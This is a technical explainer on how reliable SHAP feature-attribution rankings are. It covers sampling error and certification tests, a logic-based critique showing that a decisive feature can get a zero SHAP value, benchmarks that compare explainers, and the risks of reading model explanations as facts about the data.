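| All three rows | 3 | 5 | b, a |
| One cluster centre | 9 | 5 | a, b in every run |
| One random row | 0 or 9 | 5 | a, b in a third of runs |

The random row gives an unstable ranking, but over many runs its attributions average 3, the full-background value. K-Means gives 9 every time, so repeating it wouldn't reveal the difference from the full background. An analyst who wants to use cluster centres should first compare them with the full background on a few predictions. If the centres are the intended background, the ranking isn't wrong, but the tested explainer should use them too.

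### How close attributions swap

Suppose the attributions of two features differ by 0.02, and the difference between their effects on the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across random orders of adding the features. Averaging over n orders, or permutations, reduces the standard error to 0.2/√n. With 400 permutations, the standard error is 0.01, so the gap is two standard errors wide. A gap of 0.01 needs 1,600 permutations for the same certainty, because halving the gap quadruples the number required.

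| Permutations | Standard error | Chance of wrong order, gap 0.02 | Chance of wrong order, gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 31% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 16% | 31% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | under 0.01% | 2% |

These probabilities assume that the errors are normally distributed. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this assumption becomes accurate for both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling as the number of samples grows.

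The calculation requires the standard deviation of the difference, which can't always be worked out from the two features separately. In the worked example f = 2a − 3b + 4ac, the changes from a and from c each have a standard deviation of 2 over the six orders. Whichever of the two comes later gets the whole interaction, so when one change is larger, the other is smaller. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of 4, rather than the 2.8 it would have if the changes were independent. With unpaired sampling, a gap of two standard errors takes 16 permutations, but assuming independence would give only eight.

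According to ModelOriented, which publishes R packages for explaining models, the Python SHAP library's permutation method doesn't report standard errors. Analysts can estimate them by repeating the whole calculation and measuring the spread of the results.

More permutations reduce only the error from sampling coalitions. If all 400 permutations use the same 100 background rows, the standard error can be tiny even when a different 100 rows would reverse the order. To include the error from the choice of background rows, an analyst can redraw them for each run. Alternatively, the analyst can define the 100 rows as the background and give the same rows to the tested explainer. This removes the background error, but the ranking then explains the prediction only relative to those 100 rows.

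### Certifying the top ranks

A gap of two standard errors is less convincing if the analyst chose the two features after seeing the results. The feature that comes first may be there partly because of a lucky error, and with 20 features there are many opportunities for luck. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, present a test that allows for this:

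1. Sort the features by estimated attribution, using absolute values for a SHAP ranking, and estimate the variance of each.
2. Compare the first feature with every other. For each comparison, calculate how likely such a high score would be if the first feature's true value were no higher than the other's, given that it came first.
3. If all these probabilities are at or below a chosen error rate, such as 5%, certify first place. Then test the second feature against those below it, and so on.
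4. Stop at the first feature that fails.

The certified part of the ranking is then entirely correct with at least 95% probability. A similar test certifies which features belong in the top k, but not their order.

When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the test for first place simply requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Goldwasser and Hooker use this to estimate how many samples each of two features needs:

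$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

Here σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single samples for the two features. If σᵢ² + σⱼ² = 0.04, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 384 samples, close to the 400 permutations above.

An analyst shouldn't keep adding samples until the ordinary test passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a stricter test that stays valid however often the analyst checks. They also offer a method that discards the samples for two features it can't separate and draws new ones, which concentrates the sampling on features that are hard to separate. For one income prediction, marital status was so far ahead of the other features that it needed only the initial 100 samples.

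The test assumes that errors in different features are independent, which isn't quite true for KernelSHAP. To check whether this matters, the researchers took 30 predictions from each of five datasets and explained each prediction 50 times. For every prediction, the test certified a wrong result no more often than the chosen error rate allowed.

The test often certified few ranks, though. On German Credit, with a 5% error rate, the median number of certified ranks was one, and for more than a quarter of predictions the test couldn't certify even first place. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the median to two. A study that scored another explainer on the order of all 20 features would rely mostly on uncertified ranks.

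Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, report uncertain ranks as ranges. They test every pair of features, correct for the number of tests, and count how many features are reliably above and below each one. If feature a is reliably above b and c, but the tests can't separate b from c, then a has rank 1 and the other two share the range 2–3. They developed the method for global rankings, where the error comes from the choice of rows to explain, but the same counting works for repeated runs on one prediction. Correcting for so many tests makes it harder to separate features, and on German Credit, Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure tended to certify more of the top ranks.

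#### A measure of separation between runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how well the features' attributions stay separated across individual runs. They run an explainer 50 times on a prediction and estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions. To get the separability of two features, they divide the area where the two distributions overlap by the total area they cover, then subtract the result from 1. Separability is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separability of at least 0.9.

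For two normal distributions of equal width, this threshold requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, which leaves roughly a 3% chance that independent errors will swap the features in a given run. More runs don't make the features more separable, because they don't reduce the spread of a single run. Goldwasser and Hooker's test, by contrast, can certify any real gap given enough samples. Separability is therefore the better guide to reliability for a single run, and the test is better for an average of many runs.

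As defined, k-stability doesn't compare the last of the k features with the next one down, so a score of 3 doesn't guarantee that the right three features are on top.

Across four datasets, SHAP's rankings were generally more separable than LIME's, and on two of the datasets SHAP gave virtually identical attributions every time. Conti and colleagues warn that these results aren't evidence of accuracy. An explainer that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would get a perfect score, as long as the numbers were all different.

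### How often estimates misorder features

Checking whether a repeatable ranking is also correct requires exact values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP library's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 predictions. The models were decision trees trained on six datasets, each with six to ten yes-or-no features, so each prediction had 15 to 45 pairs of features.

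| Pairs in the wrong order | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 1–2 | 11.8% |
| 3–4 | 14.0% |
| 5–8 | 41.0% |
| 9 or more | 29.6% |

These are surprisingly poor results for such small models. If the researchers used KernelSHAP with its default budget, coalition sampling is an unlikely cause, because that budget would cover every coalition of ten features. But their description of the experiment doesn't specify the estimator or its settings. They gave SHAP a dataset sampled uniformly from all possible inputs, so error in the background data could have contributed, as could a different estimator or value function. Ties may also have added to the count, because a tiny error can rank one feature above another when their exact values are equal.

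The 3.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often SHAP rankings are correct in general, but it does justify calculating exact values for a model this small. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 possible inputs, so a program can run the model on all of them and calculate the exact ranking from the outputs.

### A procedure for comparisons

If no exact method is practical, an analyst can build a reference from repeated runs:

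1. Fix the model, the output and the version of SHAP. Decide whether the background is a fixed set of rows or a sample from a larger dataset.
2. Run SHAP several times on each prediction with new coalitions. If the background is a sample, redraw its rows as well.
3. Average the attributions over the runs, and certify as many of the top ranks as the data allow.
4. Treat the remaining features as tied with one another, and score the other explainer only on pairs that SHAP has put in order.
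5. Measure how much SHAP disagrees with itself, using the same score.

Five runs are enough to reveal serious instability but not to rule it out. A feature that ranks first in 70% of runs has a 17% chance of ranking first in five out of five. One German Credit applicant, whom the model gave a 94% chance of being a bad risk, shows what five runs can reveal:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
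|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of the "stable core" if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no such feature, while the median applicant has three. It would be unfair to mark down another explainer for ranking the loan amount above savings here, because the SHAP runs don't rank the two consistently.

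When features whose SHAP order is uncertain are treated as ties, the score covers only the pairs whose order is clear. For example, if a clearly ranks above b, c and d but the order of those three is uncertain, only three of the six pairs count, and an explainer that ranks the features a, d, c, b gets full marks. The analyst should therefore report how many pairs counted and how many predictions had none. Leaving those predictions out limits the comparison to cases with large gaps between SHAP values, where explainers may agree more.

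To measure how much SHAP rankings vary between runs, the analyst can split ten runs into two groups of five, average each group and compare the two rankings. The analyst should then compare the other explainer's ranking with those same five-run averages. If the two SHAP rankings have a rank correlation of 0.70 with each other, and the other explainer's ranking has a correlation of 0.65 with each of them, estimation error could explain much of the explainer's apparent disagreement with SHAP.

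However, an explainer can score higher than SHAP's agreement with itself. Both SHAP averages contain error, so an explainer that returned the exact values would match either average better than the averages match each other. For example, if the errors are independent and the two averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.64, the exact values would have a correlation of about 0.80 with each. An explainer that scored 0.70 would beat SHAP's 0.64 but still fall well short of 0.80.

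## Can an exact SHAP ranking be wrong about which features matter?

An exact SHAP ranking can be wrong about which features matter, depending on what "matter" means. It correctly orders the features' shares of the difference between the prediction and the average output, but it can be badly wrong about which features guarantee the prediction, or which ones matter in the world the data came from. More sampling brings an estimated ranking closer to the exact one, but it can't show that the exact ranking puts the right features first.

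### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

The sharpest criticism of SHAP uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any one feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

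Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small model on which relevance and SHAP disagree. It has two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Knowing that x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee this prediction, but knowing only that x₂ = 1 is not, because the output could also be 3/2. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

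We calculate the SHAP values assuming that all four inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values. The expected output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x₁ fixed, 5/4 with only x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed.

| Feature | Change if added first | Change if added second | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 − 3/4 = +1/4 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 0 |
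| x₂ | 5/4 − 3/4 = +1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/4 |

Feature x₁ changes the expected output in both orders, but the two changes cancel, so x₁ ranks last. Yet x₁ determines the prediction, and the feature ranked above it can't affect the prediction while x₁ stays at 1.

The same cancellation appears across the background rows. The attribution for x₁ is +1/2 compared with the row (0, 0), −1/2 compared with (0, 1), and 0 compared with the two rows where x₁ is already 1. The average is 0, the same as for a feature the model never uses.

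The exact zero depends on the numbers in this example, but the reversed order holds for a range of values. If the output for x₁ = 1 were r instead of 1, the SHAP value of x₁ would be (r − 1)/2 and that of x₂ would still be 1/4, so x₂ would rank first for any r between 1/2 and 3/2.

### How far the criticism reaches

Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that exact SHAP rankings can be wrong about which features matter, using classifiers with yes-or-no features and outputs. One of their examples returns x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee it, so x₃ is irrelevant. The exact SHAP values for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. The value for x₃ isn't zero because x₃ would have decided the output if x₁ had been 0, but both relevant features still rank above it by absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva also report classifiers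 for which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues extend the criticism to models with continuous features and outputs, including models whose output can't change abruptly. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many publications that build on SHAP.

That conclusion depends on how often the problem occurs in practice, and there is less evidence about that. In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP library on every possible input to six small decision trees. For 43 of the 112 inputs, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. But the trees came from an earlier paper that used them to illustrate SHAP's problems, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary models.

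The trees also had more than two classes, and SHAP explained the class number, so renumbering the classes would change the SHAP values without changing any decision. When the researchers had SHAP explain a yes-or-no output instead (whether the class stayed the same), they found no such errors on any of the 112 inputs.

The same change fixes the two-feature example. If SHAP explains whether the output equals 1, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets zero. Choosing a suitable output can therefore avoid some of these errors, but not all. Huang and Marques-Silva found errors in classifiers whose output was already yes or no.

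### A different question from the one SHAP answers

A defender of SHAP can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because SHAP explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of 3/4. Feature x₁ fixes the output at 1, but 1 is so close to the average that there is little difference to explain.

Part of this reply appears in Huang and Marques-Silva, who mention as a possible objection to earlier criticisms that some explainers aim to order features by importance, not to select a sufficient set. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) treats these aims as separate views of explanation. In one, the features' contributions add up to the output. In the other, an explanation is the smallest set of features that keeps the output nearly unchanged. On this account, the counterexample shows that how much each feature contributes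 and which features are enough to preserve the output are both reasonable questions, with different answers.

A weaker defence is that SHAP has been used extensively and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. The 2026 overview quotes researchers who argue this while acknowledging SHAP's limitations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, which seems right.

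The better reply shows that SHAP didn't miscalculate, but people often read the ranking as a guide to which features to change, and that reading still fails here. Changing this prediction requires changing x₁, but SHAP ranks x₂ higher. A SHAP value of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature.

Suppose another explainer removes one feature at a time and averages the output over that feature's possible values. It gives x₁ a score of −1/4 and x₂ a score of zero, correctly showing that only x₁ can change the output on its own. Yet its rank correlation with SHAP is −1. SHAP is also the wrong reference for a tool such as Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that preserves the prediction.

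In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, which the uniqueness result does not specify, and propose a new one. The critics don't reject Shapley values themselves.

### Scores based on sufficient sets

The proposed value function assigns 1 to a coalition of features if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Each feature's Shapley value is then the fraction of feature orderings in which adding that feature makes the coalition sufficient. Political scientists use the same calculation, called the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

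In the two-feature example, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the three-feature classifier, x₁ and x₂ score 1/2 each and x₃ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

These scores have weaknesses of their own as a basis for ranking. They have no negative values, so they can't distinguish features that raise the output from those that lower it. For numerical predictions, they also depend on how large a change in the output counts as a change. Take the model f = 2a − 3b + 4ac from earlier, with the input (1, 1, 1) and an output of 3, and let each feature be either 0 or 1:

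| Tolerated change in output | Minimal sufficient set | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | a, b, c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At least 3, less than 4 | a, c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| At least 4, less than 6 | a | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a strict tolerance, all three features tie, even though removing a changes the output twice as much as removing b. A looser tolerance makes b irrelevant. Strict tolerances often produce such ties in regression models, because almost every feature has some effect on the output.

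The critics' own example is also sensitive to the tolerance, because x₂ is irrelevant only if the tolerance is below 0.5. The 2024 paper sets it at 0.5, but an output of 3/2 would then count as unchanged. Knowing that x₂ = 1 would be sufficient too, and the two features would tie.

#### What the logic-based scores cost

Logic-based scores can be harder to compute than SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing logic-based scores exactly is NP-hard even for the restricted logical circuits described earlier, for which ordinary SHAP takes polynomial time. They have a polynomial-time method for models written out as a complete table of inputs and outputs, but such a table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no feature.

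The nuSHAP software estimates the scores from random feature orders and checks at each step whether the coalition of features is sufficient. Even this check is hard for complex models, so nuSHAP runs it on a finite sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same prediction.

The check is fast, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. With an ordinary dataset as the sample, if no other row has an applicant's exact income, income alone passes as sufficient. If every feature value is unique, all the features pass and tie.

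### Comparing the two rankings by model family

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP library on 11 datasets, giving nuSHAP the same sampled inputs as SHAP. They measured rank-biased overlap for the top five features, with p = 0.5. The table gives averages over predictions. Ranges cover the comparisons with SHAP's signed and absolute orders.

| Model family | Mean overlap with the logic-based ranking |
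|---|---|
| Decision tree | Iris 0.84, Mux6 0.69–0.70 |
| Logistic regression | Corral 0.50–0.53, Adult 0.31–0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | Spambase 0.41–0.42, Connect-4 0.19–0.21, SPECTF 0.19–0.20 |
| Boosted trees | DNA 0.17–0.43, Clean1 0.12–0.17, Coil 0.05–0.08 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. That is too strong for several of these datasets. With this score, random rankings would average about 0.03 for Spambase's 57 features and 0.04 for Connect-4's 42, so the measured overlaps are well above chance. For Iris, random rankings would average about 0.41, because it has only four features, but the measured overlap is about twice that. (The way the software orders tied features could also raise or lower these scores.)

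The overlap varies widely between single predictions within each dataset. On Spambase it ranged from almost zero to 0.94, so the average is a poor estimate of the overlap for any one prediction.

The lowest overlaps are the hardest to interpret. SHAP evaluated every coalition for the decision trees and logistic regressions but used random sampling for the boosted trees and the image network. On MNIST, where the sampling has to cover hundreds of pixels, much of the disagreement could be estimation error. The first two rows are better evidence against exact SHAP rankings, although they show the highest agreement.

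nuSHAP averaged between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per prediction on the tabular datasets and 48.9 seconds on MNIST. It was slower than SHAP on the smallest problems and faster on the largest, including MNIST. However, nuSHAP reused SHAP's sampled inputs, so these times aren't a clean comparison of how long each method takes on its own.

### Tests with known answers

Comparing SHAP with logic-based scores can't show which ranking is better, because each is correct by its own definition. Other researchers have built tests in which they know the right answer or can score an explanation without comparing it to another explainer's. These tests also need a definition of a correct answer, and the choice of definition often determines which explainer scores best.

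The 2021 benchmark on simulated data by Liu and colleagues makes this easy to see because it scores the same explanations in five ways. Besides SHAP, SHAPR and LIME, they tested MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of a tree ensemble, and breakDown, which adds features in a single order, starting with the largest effects. These are the results for a neural network whose features had correlations of 0.5:

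| Test | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact conditional SHAP | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with effects of removing one feature | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Effects in the expected order as features are added | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Removing top features and retraining | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
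| Error in predicting the effect of noise (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The first test favours Shapley-based methods by definition, and SHAPR in particular, because SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values. The second would give a perfect score to an explainer that only reported the effect of removing each feature. breakDown came last on the first test but first on the third, where no method scored far from random attributions.

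A high score on the first test didn't guarantee success on the others. For a decision tree trained on simulated wine data, SHAPR had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact conditional values. Yet it scored 0.55 when the researchers removed its top features and retrained the model, while random attributions scored 0.70. Retraining is an imperfect test when features are correlated, but a score below random still counts against using conditional rankings to judge which features a model needs.

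#### Models with known additive effects

Carmichael and Scheirer took the correct answer from the model's formula. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms that could involve one or more features, and drew the features independently. They also trained additive models and neural networks with a similar structure on real data. The value of each term is known for every prediction, so they could check whether an explainer recovered it.

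Error is the cosine distance between two sets of contributions, which is 0 when they have the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. The results for the trained models also appear in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023). The table gives the range over six models of tabular data and the result for one image model. Partial dependence, in the last row, is the average prediction when one feature takes a given value.

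| Explainer | Tabular models | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.000–0.003 | 0.049 |
| SHAPR (two tabular models only) | 0.111–0.209 | 0.175 |
| LIME | 0.062–0.949 | 0.253 |
| MAPLE | 0.270–0.962 | 0.318 |
| Partial dependence | 0.278–0.821 | 0.660 |

The test almost guarantees SHAP's very large lead. In a purely additive model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its term minus the term's average, and the researchers added the average back before comparing, which gives the term itself.

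The test also favours SHAP when features interact. It groups features that share a term, then compares the group's total attribution with the total of the group's terms. In the example f = 2a − 3b + 4ac, with a zero baseline, it would compare SHAP's 4 + 2 for a and c with the 2 + 4 from the terms 2a and 4ac. An explainer that gave all 6 to a and nothing to c would score just as well. Exact interventional SHAP with the same background data would get a perfect score on every such model, so the test can't show whether SHAP splits an interaction sensibly.

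Carmichael and Scheirer found that every explainer, including SHAP, did worse on models with more features and interactions. Exact Shapley values would have been correct by the test's definition, so SHAP's errors must have come from KernelSHAP's estimates or settings. The researchers conclude that explainers eventually fail on complex models, which is a fair warning about the software but not evidence against exact Shapley values.

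LIME's task is harder because it estimates a slope. For a term x² at x = 1, a perfect local line has a slope of 2, so multiplying the slope by the value gives a contribution of 2, although the term contributes only 1. The averages for the synthetic formulas also cover different models, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of them and LIME for only 39%.

SHAP and SHAPR change places between the two benchmarks. SHAPR did better when the correct answer was the conditional SHAP value, and SHAP did better on real data when the correct answer came from the model's formula. That is what one would expect if each method performs best on the question it was designed to answer. (It doesn't explain why SHAPR also did worse on the synthetic formulas, where the features were independent and the two versions should agree.)

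### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) test explanations without defining the correct attributions. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from it.

For SHAP and LIME, they calculated attributions for part of the training data. They sorted each feature's values into up to 20 groups and averaged the attributions within each group to get a curve of the feature's typical effect at each value. To predict the output for a new row, they took one value from each feature's curve and added these values to a constant. Partial dependence (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) already produce such curves. ALE does this by adding up a feature's effects over small intervals.

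The test covered 13 real datasets and four families of models, with 20 random splits of each dataset. The score is R², which is 1 if the rebuilt predictor matches the model perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. A second version of the test added one fitted multiplier per curve.

| Source of the curves | Added as they are | With fitted multipliers |
|---|---|---|
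| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Model's own predictions, no explanation | – | 0.781 |

SHAP came first in both versions, and LIME came last among the explainers. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets. This is better evidence for SHAP than the earlier benchmarks, because nobody chose Shapley values as the correct answer in advance.

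Much of LIME's deficit came from the size of its attributions, which its fitting procedure shrinks towards zero. Shrinking every attribution for a prediction by the same factor wouldn't change their order, so the score of 0.540 probably makes LIME's rankings look worse than they are.

The last row of the table is a control in which the researchers averaged the model's predictions instead of attributions. They write that it scores lower than every explanation method, but its score of 0.781 is higher than LIME's 0.762. SHAP scores only 0.042 higher than the control, so averaging predictions is enough to get most of SHAP's score in that version.

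SHAP's lead also depends on correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible predictor of this form. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP in all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average.

The test does favour explanations whose numbers add up to the output, which SHAP's do by design. More importantly, it doesn't check rankings for single predictions. In the two-feature counterexample, the SHAP value of x₁ is zero for the input (1, 1) and 1/2 for the input (1, 0). The curve contains only their average, 1/4, so the problematic zero is never tested. More generally, two people in the same group could swap their attributions for a feature without affecting the score, even if this changed both their rankings.

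Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether other quality measures score damaged explanations worse than intact ones. They damaged the explanations by shuffling the values along each curve, which destroys the link between a feature's value and its effect. Infidelity, the noise-based error on which MAPLE did best in the 2021 benchmark, gave the intact explanation the better score in only 35% of cases. MAPLE's win on that measure is therefore weak evidence that it explains models better than SHAP does.

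### Right about the model, wrong about the world

An exact SHAP ranking can describe a model correctly while giving a false picture of the process that produced the data. People often use the ranking to learn about that process. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers in business research that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One such paper took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer.

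To test this practice, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, their correlations and the complexity of the formula that generated the outcome. For each dataset, they trained the best model they could find and ranked its features by average absolute SHAP value. They then applied SHAP to the true formula and compared the two rankings.

The rankings usually agreed well, and SHAP did better than LIME on average, but in the worst cases SHAP's rank correlation with the true ranking fell to about 0.5. Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data, because it lets equally accurate models rely on different features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another, although the ten models compared differed in accuracy by at most three percentage points.

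In this test, the correct ranking for SHAP is also a SHAP ranking, so the errors come from differences between the trained model and the true formula, plus any estimation error. They don't show whether Shapley values are a good measure of importance. An exact SHAP ranking of the wrong formula can still mislead someone studying customers.

Even a perfect model can lead to this kind of mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) examines features that have no relationship with an outcome but still help a model predict it. Suppose a blood marker is the sum of a disease signal and a personal baseline unrelated to the disease. A model given both the marker and the baseline can subtract the baseline from the marker and recover the signal exactly.

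A patient with a signal of 1 and a baseline of 3 has a marker of 4. If both features average zero, interventional SHAP gives the marker 4 and the baseline −3. The baseline gets a large attribution because the model relies on it. Conditional SHAP reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the signal and the baseline are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, it gives the marker 1.5 and the baseline −0.5.

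Wilming and colleagues tested this on artificial 64-pixel images, where some pixels carried information about the class and others only helped to cancel noise. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class. SHAP did moderately well and LIME did poorly. The best methods included one that measures how each pixel varies with the model's output, a measure close to the study's definition of importance.

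This definition counts SHAP as wrong for correctly reporting what the model uses. A doctor needs the attribution of −3 to check whether the model relies on the baseline, but should test directly in the patient data whether the baseline is linked to the disease.
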